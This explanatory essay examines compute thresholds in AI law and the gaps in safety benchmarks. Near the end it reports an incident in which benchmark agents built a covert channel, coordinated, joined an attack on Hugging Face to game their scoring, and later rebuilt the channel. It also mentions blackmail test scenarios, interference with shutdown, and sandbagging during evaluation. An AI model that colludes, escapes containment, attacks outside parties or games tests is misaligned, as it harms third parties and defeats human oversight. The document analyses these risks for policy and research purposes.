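Testers need a working model before they can ask it to break into a network or change someone's mind. Lawmakers wanted rules that would apply earlier, while a company was still planning or training the model. In 2023 they settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which chips perform them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal overview, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. News reports sometimes confuse the total with the speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, for example, gives the American threshold in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip,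 which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. One chip running at full speed for a week would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, 1,000 chips would need about a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and they would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

### Estimating compute from size and data

Outsiders usually don't know how many chips a company used, or for how long. They can still estimate training compute if they know the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

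training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. Training one of them on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² operations (6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion), or about 1/440 of the EU threshold. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

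Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe both methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that has the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper. Regulators could compare the two results to check the figure a company declares.

### Epoch AI's records

The formula for training compute works for old models as well as new ones, so researchers could put decades of AI systems on a single chart. Epoch AI maintains the best-known database, which had grown to more than 800 systems according to its *2023 Impact Report*. The data showed that the compute used to train notable models had increased about fourfold every year since 2010. No benchmark covers a period nearly that long. Heim and Koessler used Epoch's data for their charts, and the think tank CNAS relied on Epoch's analysis in a report that it hoped would bring the analysis to policymakers.

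Training compute records are weakest for the models the laws are mainly about, because leading companies often keep model size and training data secret. According to Heim and Koessler, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU by July 2024 with an officially reported figure above 10²⁵ operations. The figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were outsiders' estimates.

### The thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | What it required or proposed | Status |
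|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers notify the government and share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶, and a cost of at least $100 million | Safety testing | Vetoed |
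| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Large developers publish their safety policies | In force since January 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶. Both states adopted the federal threshold after the federal rule had been revoked.

Under the EU law, a company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can also argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite the amount of compute.

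### How lawmakers chose the numbers

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) found no justification in any of the policies, including the American order and the EU law, for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a larger or smaller figure. Participants' accounts only partly explain the choice.

The EU's category of systemic risk emerged late in the negotiations, in autumn 2023. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission and the Spanish presidency of the EU Council guided the final agreement. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission suggested at a briefing that December that the threshold was meant to capture the leading models of the time. It also said that lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would cover GPT-4 or Gemini. These statements are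 hard to reconcile, because nobody could set a threshold to capture current models without some idea of how much compute they had used.

The day after the political agreement, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) called the 10²⁵ threshold too high because it seemed to cover only GPT-4, possibly Gemini, and one or two others.

The American threshold was deliberately set above the training compute of existing models. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball, an outside commentator, interpreted the basic intention as getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their safety plans. The clearest explanation from a lawmaker came from Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, the Californian bill that copied the threshold. He wrote that 10²⁶ would exclude models that people had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities,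 ABC News reported. His explanation connects the threshold to danger, but the threshold only marks where testing had stopped, which doesn't show that danger begins there.

There is little evidence that Epoch's records influenced either number. Epoch says that it supported the Commission's research centre and a British government department in 2023, but it does not claim in its report for that year to have helped set the thresholds. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers published long after the decision, cites Epoch's estimate that a 10²⁵ training run costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the 2025 study for the Commission, and Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists paid consultations with the EU AI Office. These links show that Epoch helped officials interpret and maintain the rule. Drafters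 in 2023 could have used its database, but they could also have asked the companies.

Both compute thresholds are round powers of ten, chosen by reference to existing models. None of the people involved has described setting a threshold by estimating how much compute a model would need to cause a particular harm.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate compute before they start. The companies that rent out chips can help verify the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute also tracks cost. By their estimate, the computing for a 10²⁵ run costs about $7 million and for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. (The Commission's figure for 10²⁵ is several times higher, partly because Heim and Koessler assumed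 cheap chip rental and left out staff and earlier experiments.)

Heim and Koessler argue in three steps that training compute gives some indication of a model's danger. More compute reduces a model's loss, which measures the errors in its predictions. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Heim and Koessler accept that each link is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the links were linear, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

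They conclude that compute should determine which models get a closer look, and that tests of the model should usually determine which safeguards it needs. Other laws use simple numbers in this way. For example, American environmental regulators first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carry out a fuller risk assessment only if it does. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute is the easiest measure to obtain but the least directly related to harm, while direct estimates of risk are the most directly related but too unreliable to use alone. They place capability tests between the two.

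Hooker doubts that compute works even as a filter, because its relationship with risk keeps changing and nobody is good at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. One of Hooker's examples is Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. The gap in compute is smaller, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the formula above, Falcon used about five times as much compute, so the example still supports Hooker's point, though less dramatically.

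Hooker also argues that some known harms, such as toxic text and leaked personal data, occur in models far below the thresholds. This is a good reason to have other rules for those harms, but a weaker objection to a filter intended for weapons and cyberattacks. Hooker proposes keeping compute as one part of an index of several measures, with a threshold that moves automatically each year to cover a fixed share of new models. Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute should not decide everything. They disagree with Hooker mostly about how quickly it will stop being useful, and expected any change to be gradual.

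### Reasoning training, distillation and computing at use

In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, whose models the EU law covers, described how the link had quickly weakened. When the EU drafted its law, 90% to 99% of training compute went to pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies have since added a stage of reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems at length.

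OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training for o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. This is partly guesswork, since OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and o1 also spent longer on each answer.

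A law that adds up all training operations counts reasoning training but gives every operation equal weight, so a model could gain a lot of ability with little increase in its total. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, since later stages usually added about 1%. That advice soon became outdated. Reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, according to Epoch AI, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that began at a tenth of pre-training would overtake it in four to seven months. The 2025 study by Erben, Heim and colleagues recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it.

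In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and regulators typically count only the student's compute, leaving out the teacher's. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, though such a large reduction may not be possible for today's leading models. Developers also use models to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU counts the compute used to generate such text, but the American order did not.

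Users can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer. Epoch AI reported in 2023 that this could improve performance as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would, but would require 10 to 1,000 times more compute when the model is used. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 10²⁵ or more, yet remain below the EU threshold.

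Better algorithms have a similar effect over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that they are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. After two and a half years at that rate, a developer would need only a tenth as much compute for the same performance. A threshold set in December 2023 to match a given level of ability would therefore have been ten times too high by mid-2026.

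These techniques also improve the largest models, so the models with the most compute may still be the most capable. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. This is a sensible use of the data, but the threshold then indicates a model's rank, which doesn't show whether the model can help someone make a weapon. If all the leading models can, the one ranked thirtieth may be able to as well.

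### A theory of risk

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that compute thresholds "operationalize a theory of what risk is". On that theory, danger comes mainly from very large models, and governments can contain it by controlling the chips. The American order listed weapons and cyberattacks as its concerns, but the amount of compute triggered its requirements. Gupta and Reddie think that officials never properly defined the harm they wanted to prevent, and that compute gradually took its place.

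They give military examples that no compute threshold would cover. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, running on modest hardware. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, was created to train a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

These examples show that small models can be dangerous, but the thresholds were meant for general-purpose models, and governments have other laws for weapons. Gupta and Reddie's political argument is stronger. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that used training compute to decide which models faced export restrictions. Within four months, under a new administration, the department said it would withdraw the rule, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy. Because the rule did not define the danger precisely, the department could drop it without having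 to show that the danger had passed.

Gupta and Reddie would define AI weaponization by what a system can do or what someone intends to do with it, and measure it with regularly updated benchmarks. Their definition includes any AI that creates "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could cover much ordinary military software. The benchmarks would also have the same problems as the hacking and biology tests.

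Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply to critics that no better early signal exists. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued this in 2024, before Gupta and Reddie wrote. Regulators can count a model's users only after its release, and testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be too expensive for small companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can run good tests themselves, and that little is lost if a harmless model has to be registered. Companies also need to know whether a rule applies to them. A law firm's article in the JOLT Digest (2026) criticises operation counts but warns that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

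This reply justifies using compute to decide where to look first, but it does not answer Gupta and Reddie's complaint that the law should specify what officials are looking for. A government could keep the threshold and also name the harms that the later tests must address.

Convenience explains much of the choice of compute, and in this case it is also a large part of the argument for using it. A regulator who wants to act before training ends cannot test the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist. Convenience is a weaker reason not to explain or update the threshold.

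### What compute does not measure

Compute thresholds leave their clearest gap in biology. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised tools, such as models that predict protein shapes, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Their abilities also depend more on the quality of their data. The American order tried to allow for this with a lower threshold of 10²³ for biological models, and Epoch AI found one protein model above it. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this threshold made sense, because there was little evidence on how compute affects such models and many developers could reach the level that mattered. The threshold disappeared with the order. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also lists dangerous specialised models that need little compute as one limit of governing AI through chips.

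Connecting a model to new tools also leaves its training compute unchanged. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes the underlying model much better at programming and also solved RAND's hacking challenges.

A model's training compute also doesn't depend on who uses the model. A company can monitor its own service but not a model that people have downloaded. Heim and Koessler say that risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself. Capability tests also miss some of these factors, but testers can at least try a model with different tools and people.

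### The EU rule and the growing number of models

Exceeding the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is one of two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools. A code of practice lists the risks that developers of models in this category should assess. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and says it may do so to keep singling out the most advanced models.

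It will probably need to. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler listed a few models besides Inflection-2 with estimated training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, and thought there might be a handful more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Those 165 models would be at least eight times as many as the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues would single out, although many will presumably be old by then.

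Raising the threshold would keep the list short, but it would not make the older models less dangerous. A model that could help someone make a weapon when it was new could still do so. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can fall behind that standard only because competitors improve. The Commission could keep such a model in the category by designating it, but it would need evidence of the model's capabilities or impact, which a count of operations cannot provide.

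## Which dangerous properties have few or no tests

Regulators can use a count of operations to decide which models to examine, but not what to look for in them. Companies and governments use lists of risks for that. One of the most common entries, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), comes from arms control and is much older than AI testing.

### A list from arms control

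The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to separate conventional weapons from weapons of mass destruction to settle its remit. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes the definition the commission adopted in 1948. The definition covered atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect".

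The commission also considered a definition that named no weapons. According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, the American adviser Franklin Lindsay proposed including anything that could do as much damage as "a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". Under Lindsay's wording, a cyberattack that caused a famine would count. Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme harm, which refers to deaths and economic damage, is closer to Lindsay's approach than to the commission's. A list of weapons is easier to turn into a test because the designer knows which subjects to ask about, but it can leave out dangers that nobody has thought to include.

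Governments never settled on one meaning of "weapons of mass destruction". Carus found more than 40 official or semi-official definitions, most of them variations on five (*Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, 2012). The US Defense Department had adopted several inconsistent ones.

Of the twelve safety policies that METR compared, six include all four types of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear): those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The policies of OpenAI, Meta and Naver include chemical and biological weapons, those of Magic and G42 include only biological ones, and Cohere's includes none of the four. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation.

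The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names four risks that companies following it must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these companies must also look for other risks. An appendix to the code lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) that could contribute to a risk. They include evading human oversight, self-replication and colluding with other AI systems.

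Testers have studied some types of CBRN weapons much more than others. WMDP, for example, has questions on biology and chemistry but none on radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can therefore report results under the heading "CBRN" when nearly all its evidence is about biology.

### What reviews of many benchmarks found

Reviews of many benchmarks can show which risks researchers tend to leave out and how often convenience affects the design of a test. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each benchmark's makers had defined, built and scored it.

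The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks took their questions only from datasets that were easy to get, which is called convenience sampling. Another 27.0% did this for part of the benchmark, bringing the total to 39.3%. The total may be lower, because elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the share that used convenience sampling. The makers of 55.2% deliberately chose at least some questions to cover a defined range of tasks.

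Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest whose questions benchmark designers often reuse. Contestants cannot use calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them does not predict how well it would handle larger numbers.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Slightly more than half offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% compared results using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These figures cover academic benchmarks in general, few of which concern dangerous capabilities, and exclude companies' private tests. When two reviewers examined the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

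Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked specifically at safety, reviewing 210 benchmarks. They sorted them by how well researchers already understood the risk:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, using predefined tests | 170 |
| New forms of a known risk | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
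| Behaviour that nobody had anticipated | 2 |

The first group makes up 81% of the total. Some imbalance is unavoidable because comparing models requires a benchmark with fixed questions. Failing to disclose what a benchmark omits is harder to justify, and only 72 of the 210 benchmarks included a statement of which risks they did not cover.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, mainly or only scored answers as pass or fail. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that fails one question by giving bad advice about fireworks could get the same score as a model that fails one by giving good advice about nerve agents.

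Pass rates also ignore how often people make a particular request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. Hateful requests made up 0.14% of a sample of real conversations, and sexual requests made up 5.93%. Multiplying each category's share by the fraction of its requests that the model did not refuse gives about 7 failures per 100,000 requests for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a figure equivalent to 120 for sexual content, which does not match its inputs.) The estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 130, although the refusal rates differ by only about 10 percentage points.

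This adjustment alone would understate the risk from weapons. Very few people ask for help with a pathogen, so the estimated frequency would be tiny, but a single success could kill thousands. The score would also have to reflect the severity of the harm, which most of these benchmarks do not measure.

### Matching questions to the EU's list

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to directly measure the gap between benchmarks and the EU's code. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each one with the capabilities and propensities it tested. The labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

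No questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research, and none tested for collusion or conflict with other AI systems. There were 31 questions on cyberattacks, 17 on CBRN weapons and five on autonomy. By contrast, more than 100,000 concerned a model's tendency to make things up, largely because wrong answers to factual questions were labelled as hallucinations.

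The choice of benchmarks helps explain these zeros. The six benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias, and none was built to test dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, which companies use as evidence about models' ability to do AI research. They also left out specialist tests of biological risk, although their survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio. Adding WMDP's 1,681 questions on biology and chemistry would have raised the CBRN total about a hundredfold.

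The totals for broader risks are also hard to interpret. Prandi and colleagues count 88.2% of all the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation, but most of these are about hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the collection, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Of the 844 questions they count as relevant to loss of control, 813 are about misalignment and 31 are about other topics. They say the misalignment questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

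Some of the labels are probably wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, yet Gemini labeled 1,852 of them as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. The expert sample included only 30 questions from that benchmark, so it was a weak check on these labels.

The study also used an earlier version of the EU's list, with 13 capabilities and nine propensities. The study's zeros are good evidence that popular general benchmarks cannot show whether a company has met the code, but they do not prove that nobody was testing for these capabilities.

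OpenAI, for instance, was already testing parts of self-replication. Its December 2024 report on o1 describes three main tasks: renting a computer with a powerful chip, setting up another AI model on a machine, and building a paid-access service for a model. OpenAI treated these as skills a model would need before it could spread on its own. The o1 models sometimes passed the automatic grader on two tasks, but staff who read the attempts found major parts missing and did not count them as passes.

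Testers have since filled more of the gaps. By 2026, several groups were measuring how well models do AI research, and Google DeepMind had tested manipulation in conversation. Researchers have also tested models for self-replication, scheming and collusion. But *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) found no broad set of safety tests that companies applied in the same way to all the leading models. Companies differ in how they run an attack, how many attempts they allow and who judges the result, so two companies can report testing for the same risk without producing comparable evidence.

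### When a safety score measures something else

A risk can also go unmeasured even when a benchmark for it exists. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and training compute. Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with one or both. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model.

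Tests of weaponization risk showed the opposite pattern, with more capable models looking less safe. This would be expected if the tests measured knowledge that could help with a weapon. Scores on dangerous capability tests should usually rise with general ability, so the correlation is not a fault in itself. But a test that only tracks general ability gives a company little information beyond what an ordinary benchmark provides.

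Newer tests of AI agents have related problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four of these tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

A program that called every record unsafe would catch all the unsafe ones. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, 52.7% of its warnings would also be correct. Its score would be:

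F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

A program that makes no judgement scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Someone choosing a model by this score could therefore prefer the program to those five models.

The agent tests also disagreed about which models were safest. Llama-3.1-8B came first among 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Yet on R-Judge it correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish refusing a task from trying and failing, so an incompetent model can look safe. Wang and colleagues point out that the tests can disagree without any of them being invalid, because they measure different behaviour. A company therefore cannot use any one of them as a general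 measure of safety.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also audited five benchmarks, but these were much more alike, all testing whether models comply with harmful requests. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, another ready-made list. The researchers gave every benchmark's questions to 13 open models, then graded the same answers with each benchmark's scoring method.

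Changing the scoring method typically changed the study's results more than changing the questions did, although the study included too few models to establish this. For example, ForbiddenQuestions' own method rated 97% of answers to its questions unsafe, while JailbreakBench's method, which looks for specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

The usage policies did not give the benchmarks a shared meaning for every harm either. The benchmarks agreed on a model's ranking in only four of ten categories more closely than one would expect from their general scoring habits. They agreed fairly well where it was easier to say what a harmful answer would look like, as with fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

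These two audits mostly test whether a model will do something harmful, whereas dangerous capability tests measure whether it can. But companies need both kinds of evidence to decide whether a release is safe, and a grader that cannot recognise useful help with an attack would cause errors in either kind of test.

### Nuclear weapons and secret information

A developer may recognize a risk but be unable to test for it fully because the necessary information is secret. OpenAI assessed whether o1 could help someone make radiological or nuclear weapons, but it used no classified US information. The company said this limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive test would require working with the US Department of Energy.

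OpenAI used three substitutes. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had no training to refuse harmful requests. They rated 32 of the conversations low risk and ten medium risk. Four had at first seemed high risk, but further review lowered their ratings. The model also answered two sets of multiple-choice questions written by one nuclear engineer: 222 on general nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones on subjects such as enrichment and sabotage. The released version scored 70% on the harder set.

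From this, OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help with such weapons, but repeated that it could judge only what it was able to test. This caveat matters because the tests could have missed the most useful kind of help. If a model worked out a secret design detail, testers without access to the secret might not know whether the answer was right. The questions measured o1's knowledge of nuclear engineering, which is a reasonable proxy for how much it could help in the early stages of a project but a poor one for the parts that governments keep secret.

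The lack of tests may matter less for nuclear weapons than it would for biological ones. CSIS considers nuclear proliferation by far the hardest to bring about of the dangers it examined, because AI cannot supply enriched uranium, precision manufacturing or specialised facilities. It cites research suggesting that AI could help states that already have scientists and a civilian nuclear industry, for example with decisions about centrifuges. A trial with novices would miss this danger, and companies cannot run one with a government's weapons programme.

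Some policies do refer to states. Anthropic's, for example, has a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. OpenAI assessed o1 against thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current policy tracks only the first two. It may have dropped the other two because they are hard to test, or because it judged that AI adds little to the nuclear danger.

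Secrecy is only one reason data can be missing. Companies hold the records of long relationships between people and chatbots, and many victims of cyberattacks would rather not publish the details. Because this information exists, governments could do a lot to close the gap by giving cleared testers access to it. The results would probably have to remain secret too, so outside researchers could not check them.

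### Tests that could cause the harm

Other properties are hard to measure even with enough data, because a realistic test would be dangerous. The most direct way to find out whether a model can survive on the internet outside its developer's control is to let it try. OpenAI avoided that by testing o1 on separate tasks, but the results could not show whether a model would manage the whole process while someone was trying to stop it.

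Biologists can sometimes use a safer substitute. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria rather than people. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. This is strong evidence that AI can help experts design a working virus. It is weaker evidence that AI can help them design human pathogens, which researchers could not responsibly test by making them.

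Cyberattacks seemed to be the exception, because testers could build a harmless target and cut it off from the outside world. The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that this separation could fail. The company was running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. It had started tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another.

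According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked so they could pass, not to steal the answers.

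ExploitGym scored whether an agent had completed its task, so an agent that gave up on an impossible task could get the same score as one that helped attack Hugging Face. The benchmark had no score for coordination between agents or for attempts to get around human control, both of which are on the EU's list. A test that runs one agent at a time could not have revealed the coordination.

METR and a researcher from another organisation found out what had happened by examining more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This kind of evidence is much harder to compare between models than a score, but it can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

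A benchmark for collusion might not have predicted the attack, because agents might cooperate in a simple game but not in a long test, or the reverse. There had also been a warning without any benchmark. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training had used shared systems as a channel to coordinate and cheat weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but agents recreated the channel within days.

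CSIS argues that, after such failures of containment, safe tests should not try to reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises perfectly. Following that advice will deliberately leave some gaps. Testers can still document how their test differs from the real situation, which the EU's code suggests as one way to show that a result applies outside the test.

### Properties nobody has defined well enough

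Better access and safer laboratories would not help much if testers do not know what to look for. Loss of control is the clearest example. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists possible causes as different as self-replication, deception, power-seeking and misalignment with human values.

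Parts of this definition are specific enough to test. Researchers can tell a model that they are about to switch it off and see whether it interferes. They can also put it in invented situations, as Wang and colleagues did with 100 decisions in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the 21 models with results on both this test and a measure of general knowledge, those with more general knowledge tended to behave worse. These results are useful, but they come from fictional situations, and people may still be able to control a model that commits blackmail in a story.

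Misalignment with human values is much vaguer, because people disagree about values. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a concept without an agreed definition, and say that such concepts are common in tests of alignment. When a concept is this unclear, available material can easily be used to test it, as the philosophy questions that Prandi and colleagues counted under misalignment show. These questions have right answers and a program can grade them, but they test what a model knows, such as Kant's view of lying, rather than whether it is honest.

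The final EU code includes one item missing from Prandi and colleagues' version of the list, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". This describes a harm but not the abilities a model would need to cause it. Sorting through photographs, summarising private messages and ranking job applicants might all qualify. A tester would first have to describe a specific route to the harm, much as the WMDP team did for attacks with biological weapons.

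Evading oversight is easier to define, but it can make every other test less reliable. The code's definition of deception includes a model recognising that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly. If a model could do this well, a low score on a biology or hacking test would no longer be good evidence that it lacked the ability. Low scores have been more informative than high ones on several tests of dangerous capabilities, so a lack of tests for evading oversight could make the evidence from those tests much weaker.
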